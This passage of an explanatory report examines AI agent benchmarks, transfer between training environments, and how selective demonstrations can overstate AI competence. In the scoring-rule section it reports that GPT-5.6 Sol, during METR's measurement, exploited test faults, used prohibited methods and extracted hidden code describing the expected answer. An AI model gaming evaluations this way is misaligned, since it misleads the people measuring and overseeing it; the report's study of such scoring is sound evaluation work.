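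In many tasks, the agent also has to talk to a customer, played by a language model, who may reveal what they want only gradually. The same model then judges the agent's work against a checklist of about ten items, and the agent passes only if it satisfies all of them, as in SWE Atlas. (A program checks 30 of the tasks instead.)

Claude Sonnet 5 passed the most tasks (58.5%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (57.1%), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (56.8%) and GPT-5.5 (56.5%). The leaderboard has no human scores, so it can't show whether a competent clerk would do better or worse.

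Despite these similar totals, the models differed on particular kinds of work. On the 106 tasks that an ordinary employee might do, GPT-5.5 passed 62 and Sonnet 5 passed 51, although Sonnet 5 did better overall. On 60 tasks about finding the best choice, schedule or allocation, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 65% and GPT-5.5 passed 38%. No model led in every field, and each field had too few tasks to establish which model is best at it.

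Shen and colleagues also analysed the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.7. Poor planning accounted for 36.7% of them and broken constraints for 16.5%, while errors in using tools were much less common. Claude had a similar weakness in Odoo, where it could operate the software but lost track of the rules on harder tasks.

To check the automated judge, the researchers had five language models grade the same work, and all five agreed on 86.3% of checklist items. As the researchers say, the judges could still all make the same mistakes. The bathroom picture shows how that could happen, although most *OmniaBench* tasks leave records that are much easier to check than a 3D model.

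Progress in ordinary work seems to be broad. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 written tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. They found that models had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow areas. This pattern fits both the deep and the contingent explanations of benchmark scores. The researchers chose tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their result doesn't extend to other parts of the same jobs.

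### Work that the tests leave out

None of these benchmarks includes manual work. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialised commercial software or communication between people. It covers mostly digital occupations by design, so its results provide little evidence about jobs in which computer work is a small part.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and work done in a team, such as managing a project. It also excludes jobs whose results take time to appear, such as writing a plan to improve a shop's position in search results, which nobody could judge until months later.

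*OmniaBench* includes customer conversations, but language models play the customers. They have no memory of past disputes and don't take their business elsewhere after a rude reply. Each task also ends after one conversation, whereas an account manager may deal with the same customer for years.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that agents can take over whole jobs. They expect workers to hand over more individual tasks and spend more time planning and checking, as many programmers already do. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, somebody has already decided what needs doing, gathered the files and written the brief, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

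## Does training on some kinds of task improve others?

A company could build a very broad assistant by training it separately on bookkeeping, contract law, spreadsheets and a thousand other kinds of work. A rival could train on only a hundred of them and find that the skills carried over to the rest. Customers might not notice any difference on these tasks, because both assistants would do all of them well. But the first assistant would have learned much less that it could apply to work neither company had trained for.

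Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Transfer should be strong if one underlying ability produces most benchmark scores (the deep explanation) and weak if developers have to train each ability separately (the contingent explanation). Training experiments can help show which explanation is right, because researchers control what the model is trained on.

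### Practising in one environment

Researchers usually measure an open model's success rate in several environments, train it by reinforcement learning in only one, and then test it in all of them again. The change in success rate in the other environments measures transfer. It can be negative because training adjusts parameters the model also uses for other tasks.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran this experiment at Meta on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They used four text-based environments:

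- In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that matches a description.
- In Sokoban, it pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting the box stuck.
- In ALFWorld, it does household chores with commands such as "open fridge".
- In SciWorld, it uses similar commands to carry out experiments in a laboratory.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers first had it imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and sample attempts from WebShop and ALFWorld. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning, with the practised environment in bold.

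| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Training in one environment raised the score there by 36 points on average, but it lowered the score in every other environment, by about 4 points on average. ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar commands, yet training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score more than training in Sokoban did.

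### What reduced the losses

Losses were smallest after training in SciWorld and Sokoban, where the agent had a lot to read at each step and needed many steps to finish. ALFWorld gave the agent the least to read at each step, and WebShop took the fewest steps. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

They tested one of these factors directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training. A room in ALFWorld, for example, might contain a monitor showing a shopping page, which the agent had to learn to ignore. They tried this with the starting model above and with another that had practised briefly in WebShop but had not imitated demonstrations. The extra details raised 11 of the 15 scores in unpractised environments, in one case from 15.0% to 24.8%, but 14 of the 15 were still below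 the starting model's scores.

Having the model write out its reasoning before each action also seemed to help. After training in ALFWorld, the model succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1.0% without it, although it had improved greatly at ALFWorld either way. The model trained without reasoning may have learned habits that worked only in ALFWorld. But the researchers also turned its reasoning off during the test, which may explain some of the drop. Reasoning didn't always help, since models trained in WebShop did better at Sokoban without it.

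Demonstrating a task early in training seems to protect that skill but may leave others more vulnerable. Training in Sokoban lowered the WebShop score from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model that had imitated sample attempts, and from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model that had not. The demonstrations did not include Sokoban, and the model that had imitated them lost about a third of its Sokoban score when it was trained on other tasks, while the other model lost nothing. A developer who demonstrates a thousand kinds of work might therefore keep a model good at all of them without improving it at anything else.

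### Small gains in other models

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used the same design with five environments and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training raised scores in the practised environment by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one. In the other environments, scores rose by an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points, less than a tenth as much. Of the 40 individual scores in unpractised environments, 28 rose and 12 fell.

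The largest gains came where the tasks had something in common. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on SearchQA, in which an agent answers questions with a search engine, raised its WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. Both environments reward writing good search queries and finding relevant details in long results.

Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the same model's WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. But the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, which their explanation doesn't predict.

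The two studies got opposite results even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld lowered WebShop scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment and raised them in Xi and colleagues'. The models came from different families, and Liu and colleagues' models had already been exposed to WebShop to some extent, so they had more WebShop ability to lose.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in one environment after another. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft, a game about crafting items, kept nearly all of its WebShop skill (86.3%, compared with 86.5% before the TextCraft training). A model trained in all five environments in turn did about as well as one trained on a mixture of them from the start. This suggests that a company could add skills one at a time, whether or not those skills transfer.

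Practice in several environments may prepare a model better for a new one. *LatentGym* (2026) trained models in three kinds of environment and tested them in a fourth. They earned 14% more reward on average than the untrained model, with the largest gains in Hangman and a number-guessing game. The training used series of related tasks, so that a model could learn to apply what it had found out in earlier ones. *Connect the Dots* (2026) also reports some improvement in unseen environments after training on series of tasks, but calls its results preliminary. Success in a new guessing game is transfer to a new environment, one of the three grades of novelty, and is little evidence of transfer to a new domain such as accounting.

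### Learning to use a computer

A coding agent can use the same few tools for many kinds of work, so skill with those tools might transfer further than skill at a particular game. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing models with and without a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with a command line, a file editor and internet access. The tests covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, understanding long documents and following detailed instructions.

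Seven models first received the sandbox without extra training. This raised 34 of the 42 scores (one for each model in each of six areas) and lowered the other eight. GPT-5 rose from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics but fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, scored lower with the sandbox than without it in four of the six areas.

The sandbox can also help with work that isn't programming. In one task, a model had to write three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and no words in common. It wrote a program that combined parts of sentences and checked the results, and found 363 sets that met the conditions. The improvement in such cases comes from access to tools, since the model itself hasn't changed.

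The researchers then trained two models inside the sandbox. The training tasks were questions about documents such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and news. The sandbox stored these documents as files, often among irrelevant ones, so the model had to find and read the right file to answer. None of the training tasks came from the test benchmarks. The table gives average scores over the six areas.

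| Model | No sandbox, before training | No sandbox, after training | Sandbox, before training | Sandbox, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.6% | 31.2% | 26.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 28.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% | 36.7% |

Training inside the sandbox added 10 points to the 4-billion-parameter model's score, but part of that gain only recovered what the model had lost by being put in the sandbox. In mathematics, it scored 46.0% without the sandbox, 32.5% with it, and 53.3% with it after training, so about two thirds of the improvement from training was recovery. Before training, the model took an average of 23.7 turns per task and seldom used the tools productively. Afterwards, it took 7.0 turns and used the tools more often. It had mainly learned how to work with a computer, which helped in every area.

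The 30-billion-parameter model could already use a computer. The sandbox alone raised its average by nearly 6 points, and training added only about 2 more. Almost all of the gain from training came from long documents, the area most like the training tasks, where the model's score rose from 23.9% to 36.1%. The other five areas gained an average of 0.3 points.

Cheng and colleagues also trained the smaller model on other material. Training on mathematics problems raised its average in the sandbox from 26.1% to 34.1% and its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.2% to 15.2%. Training on software tasks raised the SWE-bench Verified score more, to 17.4%, but left the average for the six other areas almost unchanged at 26.3%, with declines in four of them. Cheng and colleagues say that all the training sets produced some transfer, but the evidence for transfer from software tasks is weak. These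 results suggest that training on programming doesn't automatically make a coding agent general, at least in a model this small.

### From one software task to another

Even within software, transfer depends on what the model practises. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed four training tasks that are simpler to set up than real bug fixes. The agent has to find the function that matches a description and add a comment to it, locate the code responsible for a reported bug without fixing it, mark every piece of code that a given function uses, or rewrite a function that the researchers have removed.

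Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was trained to imitate 4,470 successful attempts by stronger models, mostly from the Claude family and Qwen3-235B. This training did not use reinforcement learning. The table compares the result with training on collections that contain only bug fixes.

| Training tasks | Fixing bugs | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym (bug fixes only) | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
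| R2E-Gym (bug fixes only) | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith (bug fixes only) | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym (the four simpler tasks) | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Two of the three bug-fixing collections made the model worse at writing tests. Hybrid-Gym improved all three skills, although it did not train the model directly on any of them. The collections differ in size, and SWE-Gym has only 491 examples. But in a comparison using similar numbers of examples on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on 500 examples of finding functions raised the bug-fixing score to 12.8%, compared with 10.6% for training on SWE-Gym's bug fixes.

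The likely reason is that these jobs share most of their steps. Xie and colleagues found that agents spend about 70% of their actions on reasoning, searching through the project and writing code, and that they use many of the same search commands in different jobs. Further experiments on 50 easier bug fixes suggest that the shared routine is quite specific. When the model learned to report its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file, most of the benefit for bug fixing disappeared. Training on short, single-file programming exercises also helped little with work on whole projects.

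Training on the same projects that appear in the test was no better than training on other projects, and examples from 500 projects helped more than the same number of examples from seven.

As with the small model in the sandbox, some of what transferred was the basic ability to operate the harness. The 32-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating the same action in about 29% of its bug-fixing attempts before training and 2% afterwards. An agent such as Claude Code can already operate its harness, so the same training would probably help it less.

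### Code in the first stage of training

Evidence that training on code helps with other tasks is older than most coding agents. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often included source code in the training data even when they did not intend the model for programming.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025, first released in 2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues measured how training on code affects performance on other tasks. They trained models with 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and code. Compared with training on text alone, adding code raised scores on natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative increases, so an 8.2% gain would take a model from answering 50% of questions correctly to about 54%.

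The order of the training data also mattered. A model trained on half code and half text throughout improved at reasoning by only 3.2%. The larger gain came from starting with that mixture and then continuing mostly with text.

Nobody has established why code helps. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists earlier suggestions, including that code is logically consistent, less ambiguous than ordinary language and built from smaller parts. The models behind this finding were also tiny by current standards. Since nearly all large models are now pretrained on a great deal of code, the finding can't explain why some of them are broader than others.

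Pretraining also makes later transfer harder to interpret. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, attributes the strong transfer in mathematics, code and science to how often these subjects appear in pretraining text. On tests of abstract logic, which appears less often, models gain little from training in other domains. If this explanation is right, later training may partly bring out skills that a model already learned in pretraining, and it would help less with work that people rarely write about.

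### What developers choose to buy

AI companies know more about transfer in large models than they publish, but their spending offers some evidence about it. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people who build or use training environments. Developers began with environments for mathematics and code, and demand is now growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports, making pivot tables and updating customer records. Suppliers build imitations of Slack, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal for models to practise on.

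Most training tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and exclusive use costs four to five times as much. According to The Information, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. If practice at programming had taught models to do office work well, companies would have less reason to buy these tasks and environments. One supplier said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. In Cheng and colleagues' small model, however, they transferred better than software tasks.

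But a company might buy these tasks even if training transferred well from other work. Suppose that practice on other work has already raised a model's success rate on expense reports from 40% to 75%, and that direct practice would raise it to 90%. Five hundred tasks at $1,000 each would cost $500,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task, which would add $1.2 million. A company with thousands of business customers could easily find the extra 15 points worth $1.7 million. It would also buy the tasks if the model had learned nothing from other work, so the purchase shows only that direct practice is worth its cost.

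Some buyers evidently expect transfer. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and draw on shared skills. The number of tasks a developer needs for each new industry would be a better sign of transfer than total spending. If transfer is strong, that number should fall as the model learns more kinds of work, but the interviews don't show whether it does.

### From small models to commercial systems

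The models in these experiments had between 470 million and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers usually trained them on one narrow kind of task. Companies train the largest commercial models on far more text and many more environments. These models might transfer skills better because they can connect a new task to more knowledge, or they might gain less from practice because they already have the basic habits the smaller models lacked.

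The effects of training varied between models, which is a reason not to extrapolate from these experiments. Training in BabyAI improved one Qwen model's performance in WebShop but worsened that of another with just over twice as many parameters. In the sandbox, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in every area after training, while the 30-billion-parameter model improved mainly at reading documents.

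Outsiders can't run the same test on a commercial model, because they don't know what it has practised. If GPT-6 Astra does well at reconciling accounts, it may have transferred skills from programming, or OpenAI may have bought thousands of accounting tasks. Barber and Denain report that some developers build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities secret. Even companies that sell training tasks often don't know whether a customer uses them for reinforcement learning or as examples to imitate.

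A developer could answer this question by training two copies of a large model, one of them without any accounting tasks, and comparing both on accounting work. Pretraining would still have exposed both copies to accounting textbooks, but the comparison would show how much of the skill came from direct practice. The developer would have to pay for a second training run, and competitors might learn from the results which kinds of practice are worth paying for.

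## When does a demonstration of wide competence mislead?

AI companies seldom publish controlled comparisons of that kind. They more often publish demonstrations, such as a proof of an old conjecture or a large program that an agent wrote in a few days. A genuine demonstration can still be poor evidence of what a system usually does, because the company chose what to show.

Cherry-picking means reporting favourable attempts, tasks or scoring rules without the full set they came from. The mathematician Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the human help. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

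### One success in sixty tries

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent. In 60 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and its developer can publish only a successful attempt. A far better agent, which succeeds 90% of the time, has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸), so someone who watches eight live attempts will probably see it fail at least once.

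A viewer who wants to know which of the two agents made a recording has to know how many attempts the developer made, because the recording could look the same whether the developer had one attempt or 60. A success on a single attempt announced in advance is 18 times as likely with the better agent (0.90 ÷ 0.05). If the developer was free to try 60 times, a recorded success is only 1.05 times as likely with the better agent (1.00 ÷ 0.95), so it is almost no evidence of which agent was used.

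A demonstration that shows successes in many fields can still mislead. With 60 tries in each of ten fields, the agent that succeeds on 5% of tries has a 62% chance of at least one success in every field. The agent that succeeds on 90% of tries has a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten if it gets one try in each.

Real systems vary between attempts too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the same 48 research-level mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems (13%), but only four were solved in both, so together the runs solved eight (17%). Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since one run used the ChatGPT website and the other used Epoch's own software.

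How much this matters to a user depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. If software can check the result, the user can run the agent that succeeds 5% of the time until it gets one right, which at $2 an attempt would cost $40 on average. But if the task is to draft a lease, a lawyer would have to read about 20 drafts to find a good one.

### The best of ten versions

A company can also select among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The site turned the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another would be expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

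The Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also tested this in the real Arena, where entering several private versions could improve a company's ranking even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

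Identical models can get different ratings because different voters judge them on different questions. A company that picks the version with the highest rating is therefore partly selecting for luck. With roughly 1,200 votes each, ratings of identical models would have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of ten ratings would overstate the model's quality by about 15 points. A gain of 100 points would require either far fewer votes or real differences between the versions.

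If the versions really differ, the company has a defence, because building ten versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and the chosen version may be better than the others. But this justifies the rating only if customers get the same version, and it doesn't make the ranking fair to companies that could enter only one.

### Choosing the problems

Some of the most impressive demonstrations have been in mathematics, many of them on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of these problems, of which 652 were open when Bloom and Epoch AI built a benchmark from them in August 2026. They vary enormously in difficulty. Some are famous, while others were so obscure that hardly anyone had tried them.

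A long list like this favors a system that can attempt every problem on it. A system that solved just 2% of the 652 problems would give its developer 13 solutions to announce. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao calls current models "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit" and describes their results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

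Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, provides the missing count of problems attempted. Bloom chose 68 conjectures in advance, each of which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. The agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human guidance.

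GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
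| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

(The remaining seven conjectures had fewer than two completed attempts each.)

Someone announcing these results could truthfully say that Astra had settled five important open problems, including one Erdős had worked on since 1931, without mentioning the 63 unsolved conjectures or the total bill of more than $220,000, about $44,000 per solved problem. The table also shows that Astra's ability was uneven, since it solved two conjectures every time but never solved any of the 56 others.

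Even the official score depended on a decision made afterward. Epoch's software had calculated Astra's costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's, so failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572. During that run, Astra disproved conjecture 1 for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the disproof because its cost exceeded the spending limit, so the score stayed at two instead of rising to three.

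A success rate can mislead if it combines the results of several systems, even when the number of problems is clear. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, gave ten problems to four systems, and Tao reports that expert referees passed solutions to seven of them. At least one system passed on each of the seven, so 70% is the combined score of the four systems, not the score of any single one.

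### Choosing the scoring rule

The same attempts can also produce very different scores. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. It exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the task prohibited. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

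| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding the answer key. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. A company that quoted only the figure that counts cheating as success would make its model look 24 times as capable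 as it does under METR's usual rule.

Partial credit creates a similar problem. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's policy, find the correct amount among several receipts, check it against emails and bank records, and notice a new message that changes the task. It also has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

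The benchmark checks an average of 27 details per task. Full completion requires all of them, while the partial score gives credit for each.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The choice of scoring rule changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 finishes more tasks than GPT-5.5 but has a slightly lower partial score. Opus 4.8 averaged a partial score of about 43% on the tasks it didn't finish, which explains how an agent can look half competent while leaving four out of five tasks incomplete. Partial scores are useful for tracking progress, but an employee still has to redo an expense claim that has the wrong amount.

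Comparing the 54.8% with another model's completion rate would be meaningless. The harness can also affect results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both kinds of score on the same tasks, but lets its agent run shell commands as well as operate the mouse and keyboard. It also uses a different model to play the user and to judge the parts that software can't check. As with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a fair comparison of models needs the same harness.

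### Human help in the enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, so a similar system could be valuable.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

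The request left Claude a great deal to do, but the biologists had already used their expertise to choose the family of enzymes and the place to look. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and a further protein beside it. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Judging how often Claude makes such finds would require knowing what happened to the other 19 candidates and how many other searches the laboratory had run.

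Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, then disputed the discovery's originality. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his team's. Claude might therefore have learned of the pattern from the team's conversations, but Anthropic denied this.

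The similarity alone doesn't prove a leak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Several groups were evidently close to the same idea. If Claude found the pattern independently, the result is good evidence of its ability even if Mestre found it first. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without the full prompts and a record of its training data.

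Anthropic has been more open about a different biology demonstration, in which Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. *Claude accelerates protein design* links to the prompt and reports success rates for individual targets, from 0% to 90%. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude found a working design for 14 of the 15 targets, although only 26.7% of one model's designs and 22.6% of another's worked when all the targets shared a session. In typical projects, 10% to 15% of designs work. The share of targets and the share of designs are both useful measures here, because a laboratory can test many designs and keep the ones that bind.

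### What one success can prove

One verified success proves that a system can do a task. Astra's proofs, for example, show that AI agents can settle a serious open problem in mathematics, however many attempts failed. A failure is weaker evidence that a system can't do a task, since it may be due to a bad prompt, missing tools or too small a budget.

Some model abilities have gone unnoticed. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price first got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from another Epoch benchmark of unsolved mathematics. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could then all solve it at least some of the time in Epoch's own harness. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, the commentator Ryan Fedasiuk said that two older models had reproduced one of the results in ordinary chat. His remark appears in thezvi's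 post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

These later successes were easier to achieve because the people who wrote the prompts knew which problems were within reach. Choosing one promising problem out of hundreds is a large part of the work. Even so, an evaluator who had tested the older models with a poor prompt could easily have concluded that they lacked the ability.

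Astra's 3% may also understate its mathematical ability because the agent has to write its argument in Lean, which can take far more work than an ordinary proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean. The low score was also no guide to how soon the problems would be solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many in a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

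But proof that a system can solve one mathematics problem doesn't show that it can solve most others, let alone keep a company's accounts.

### Rewriting Bun

One of the strongest demonstrations of 2026 is the rewrite of Bun, a collection of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun's code was mostly in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

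The original version of Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 11 days and wrote over a million lines for roughly $165,000. Sumner estimated a human team would have needed about a year. The new version also fixed 128 bugs.

The Rust version was put to practical use. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had used it since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Willison (2026) found a version of Bun that its developers had not yet released in his own installation of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim.

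Sumner also did a good deal of the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that he spent three hours planning with Claude before any coding began. In a passage quoted in another post by Willison (2026), Sumner says that for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, looked for problems and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong. Because the person who knew the program best was supervising, the rewrite doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

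The task also suited coding agents unusually well. The old code specified what the new code had to do, and Bun's existing tests could check both versions because the tests were in TypeScript, not Zig. The builders in AgentSWE, by contrast, had only two sample cases to check their work against.

The Bun port shows that agents can sustain a very large software project when they have good tests and an expert supervisor. Bun includes a package manager, a test runner and several other tools, so the work was fairly varied within software. The port provides no evidence about work outside programming, and little about designing a product that doesn't exist yet. It is also a single project, and Sumner, who hadn't expected it to work, might never have written about it if it had failed.

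### What a demonstration has to disclose

A developer who wants a demonstration to count as evidence of wide competence should publish:

- the full list of tasks, how the developer chose them, and whether that happened before or after seeing the results;
- the number of attempts and model versions for each task, including the failures;
- the scoring rule, with separate figures for complete and partial success and an account of any cheating;
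- the prompts, the harness, the cost and everything that people did, from choosing the problem to correcting the work;
- what the developer knows about the system's earlier exposure to the tasks or their solutions.

The tasks also have to come from different kinds of work, including some that the developer did not prepare the system for. Otherwise, even a complete record shows competence in only one field.

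Such a test need not be large. Suppose an independent evaluator draws 20 kinds of work at random from a catalogue of occupations and gives the system one attempt at one task of each kind. If the system succeeds at 18, its true success rate on tasks chosen this way is probably between about 68% and 99%. That range is wide, but we can't estimate a success rate at all from a collection of successes with no record of the failures.
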